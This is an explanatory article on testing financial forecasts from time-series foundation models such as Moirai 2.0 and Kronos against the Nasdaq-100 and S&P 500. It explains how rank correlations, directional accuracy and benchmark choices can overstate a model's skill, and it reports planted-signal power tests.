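One of Upadhyay's planned tests succeeded. With volatility-scaled returns as input, Moirai 2.0 forecast the Nasdaq-100's volatility over the next 5 minutes better than HAR, a standard regression on past volatility. Its loss on the blind data was 2.9% lower (95% interval 1.4% to 4.3%).

But the model's input already contained a volatility estimate, an average of past squared returns that gives more weight to recent ones. This average, used alone as a forecast, had a loss 4.5% lower than HAR's, and the model was significantly worse than the average. Comparing the model only with HAR would have credited the model with information that came from preparing the data.

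### A daily rank correlation that did not pay

Upadhyay found a more promising result for daily returns, after subtracting the average bias of the last 60 sessions from Kronos-small's forecasts of the next session's Nasdaq-100 return. The adjusted forecasts had a rank correlation with the outcomes of +0.133 on the validation data and +0.116 on the 349 sessions of the blind data (one-sided p = 0.015). There is only one forecast per session, so the within-day bias cannot arise.

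The plan also included a profit test. Upadhyay simulates a trader who buys or sells one small contract, worth $2 per index point, according to the sign of the forecast, and pays 0.85 points per trade. Over the blind period, this strategy earned $4,682. Always buying earned $13,587, and the 95th percentile of 200 attempts at choosing directions at random was $16,219. The forecast failed the test because it earned less than both.

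The trading profit was low for that rank correlation. If forecasts and returns were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.116, trading on the sign should have earned around $17,000 after costs. The random results imply a standard deviation of about $10,200 for the total profit.

Rank correlation and profit can differ this much because a few large moves can dominate profit but not ranks, as in the ten-day example. On 9 April 2025, the Nasdaq-100 rose 12%, or about 2,050 points, worth about $4,100 on this contract. Predicting the wrong sign instead of the right one on that day alone would reduce the strategy's profit by about $8,200, which is more than its total profit.

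The trade also uses only the sign of each forecast, whereas the rank correlation uses the order of all the forecasts. If the index rises on Monday and rises more on Tuesday, a forecaster who predicts a fall on Monday and a smaller fall on Tuesday ranks the two days correctly but loses money on both trades.

On the later data, 119 sessions from May to October 2026, the rank correlation was −0.008. Its standard error is about 0.09, so on its own it is only weak evidence against a true value of 0.116. In the S&P 500, the rank correlation was +0.034 on the blind data and +0.228 on the hold-out (p = 0.004), where the trade also beat the random results. Upadhyay does not claim the hold-out result as a success, since it was one of four results and came from the secondary market. The two indices move closely together, so a real signal should have appeared in both over nearly the same months.

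### When only the top of the ranking matters

With many stocks, a positive rank correlation can also fail to produce a profit because it averages over all of them while the portfolio holds only a few. Suppose we sort stocks into ten groups from lowest forecast to highest, and actual returns rise steadily from the first group to the ninth, but the tenth has the lowest return. The rank correlation across groups is still +0.45, but an investor who buys the tenth group gets the worst return.

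In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness at the top of rankings of Chinese stocks. They had nine language models write programs that rank 3,042 stocks each day, and simulated buying the 75 with the highest scores in 2024. When the stocks were sorted by score into ten groups, the second- or third-lowest group had the best returns for six of the nine models. Returns fell from there towards the highest-scored group, which included the stocks bought. One program had an average daily rank correlation of 0.046 and lost 7.8%, while another had −0.002 and gained 4.4%. Across 38 programs, the correlation between average daily rank correlation and portfolio return was only 0.09. Trading costs, and the large share of capital that most programs left in cash, also weakened the link.

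*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) reports a case where the model with the lowest rank correlation had the highest Sharpe ratio. It recommends showing the average return of each decile next to the rank correlation, to show whether the ranking holds in the top and bottom deciles, where the portfolio trades.

### Averages that make direction look predictable

Directional accuracy can also be high without skill when the target is an average over time. Many economists forecast next month's average exchange rate and count a forecast as right if the average rises or falls from this month's as predicted. McCarthy and Snudden (2025) show in *Predictable by Construction* that this measure is inflated even if the daily rate is a random walk.

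Let $A_m$ be the average rate in month $m$ and $Z_m$ the rate on its last day. The change in the average is

$$A_{m+1} - A_m = (Z_m - A_m) + (A_{m+1} - Z_m).$$

At the end of month $m$, the forecaster knows the first bracket, and only the second is unpredictable. If the rate rose during the month, it ends the month above its average, so next month's average will probably be higher too. With 21 trading days a month, the known part accounts for 46% of the variance of the change in the monthly average. This is the R-squared of forecasting that the rate will stay at its latest value, relative to using this month's average as the forecast. The forecast change has a correlation of 0.68 with the actual change, which implies a directional accuracy of 74% by the arcsine rule, although nobody can predict daily changes in the rate.

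In *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), McCarthy and Snudden measure how much this matters in practice. They simulate random walks and get the same 74%. For actual exchange rates against the dollar, the figure is 71% in the median country. They then test several forecasting models on 83 countries from 2004 to 2022, using the two benchmarks. The table gives the share of countries in which models that use daily or month-end data beat each benchmark at the 5% significance level, one month ahead:

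| Measure | Against this month's average | Against the latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 74–80% | 3–4% |
| Directional accuracy | 93–95% | 5–18% |

If the models had no skill, a 5% test would still find a significant result in about 5% of countries, so nearly all of the apparent predictability came from the benchmark. But for real effective exchange rates, which are inflation-adjusted averages across trading partners, the same models had significantly lower squared errors in 41–56% of countries than forecasts that simply used the latest rate, so some of those gains seem to be real.

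Overlapping averages cause a similar problem. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a 36-month average return, recalculated every month. Two successive averages share 35 of their 36 returns, so their correlation is 35/36, or 0.97, even if returns are independent. A model can therefore forecast next month's average very accurately without being able to forecast next month's return.

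### What the study could have detected

A test that finds no skill is informative only if it would have detected skill had there been any. Upadhyay checks this by planting a signal in artificial data, which keep the sizes of the real one-minute returns but give each return the same sign as the one before with a chosen probability. A forecaster counts as detecting the signal only if it has a lower absolute error than the zero forecast, a significantly lower squared error and a significantly positive rank correlation.

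The planned signals had a repetition probability of at most 55%, but at that level even an "oracle" that knew exactly how the data were made usually failed. For moves of equal size, 55% repetition gives a correlation of only about 0.046 with the 5-minute return. Over the 2,000 forecasts in each experiment, this produces a t-statistic of about 2 for the correlation and only about 1 for the improvement in squared error. Upadhyay then extended the experiment to much stronger signals, and disclosed the change. With 80% repetition:

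| Forecaster and horizon | Error ratio | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 5 minutes | 0.914–0.927 | 0.33–0.36 |
| Ridge regression, 5 minutes | 0.941–0.944 | 0.32–0.33 |
| Chronos-2 and TiRex, 5 minutes | 0.969–0.982 | 0.22–0.23 |
| Oracle, 30 minutes | 0.988–0.990 | 0.13–0.15 |
| Chronos-2 and TiRex, 30 minutes | 1.07–1.12 | 0.03 |

At 5 minutes, the two foundation models recovered a good part of the signal. At 30 minutes, they recovered almost none of it and did worse than the zero forecast. The ridge regression had an advantage because Upadhyay fitted it to data with the same planted signal, and the foundation models had no such training.

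Real intraday returns have nowhere near an 80% chance of repeating, so these experiments mainly show that the models can pick up a strong pattern over a few minutes. The study could easily have missed a weak but useful signal. Upadhyay also calculates an upper limit on the average profit from trading on the sign of each forecast. In 60% of the Nasdaq-100 cells, the upper end of the 95% interval is above the trading cost, so the data do not rule out a profitable signal there.

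The study has one author, Upadhyay, who logged the plan on a local computer with digital fingerprints of the files, not in an outside registry. Upadhyay did not keep the earlier versions and had seen the mean and standard deviation of the blind returns before fixing the plan. An AI coding agent, rather than a human reviewer, recalculated the results from the saved forecasts. The 39-day hold-out data were recorded before Upadhyay wrote the plan, and some of the Nasdaq-100 data had already been used in unrelated trading work. These weaknesses would matter more if the study claimed success, since choosing favourable tests after the fact usually produces positive results. A more important limit is that the negative result covers only two closely related indices and, apart from Kronos, only models that were not trained on the markets they forecast. Training Kronos from scratch on Nasdaq-100 data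 lowered its error ratio from 1.72 to 1.10, while fine-tuning the pre-trained version raised it to 1.99.
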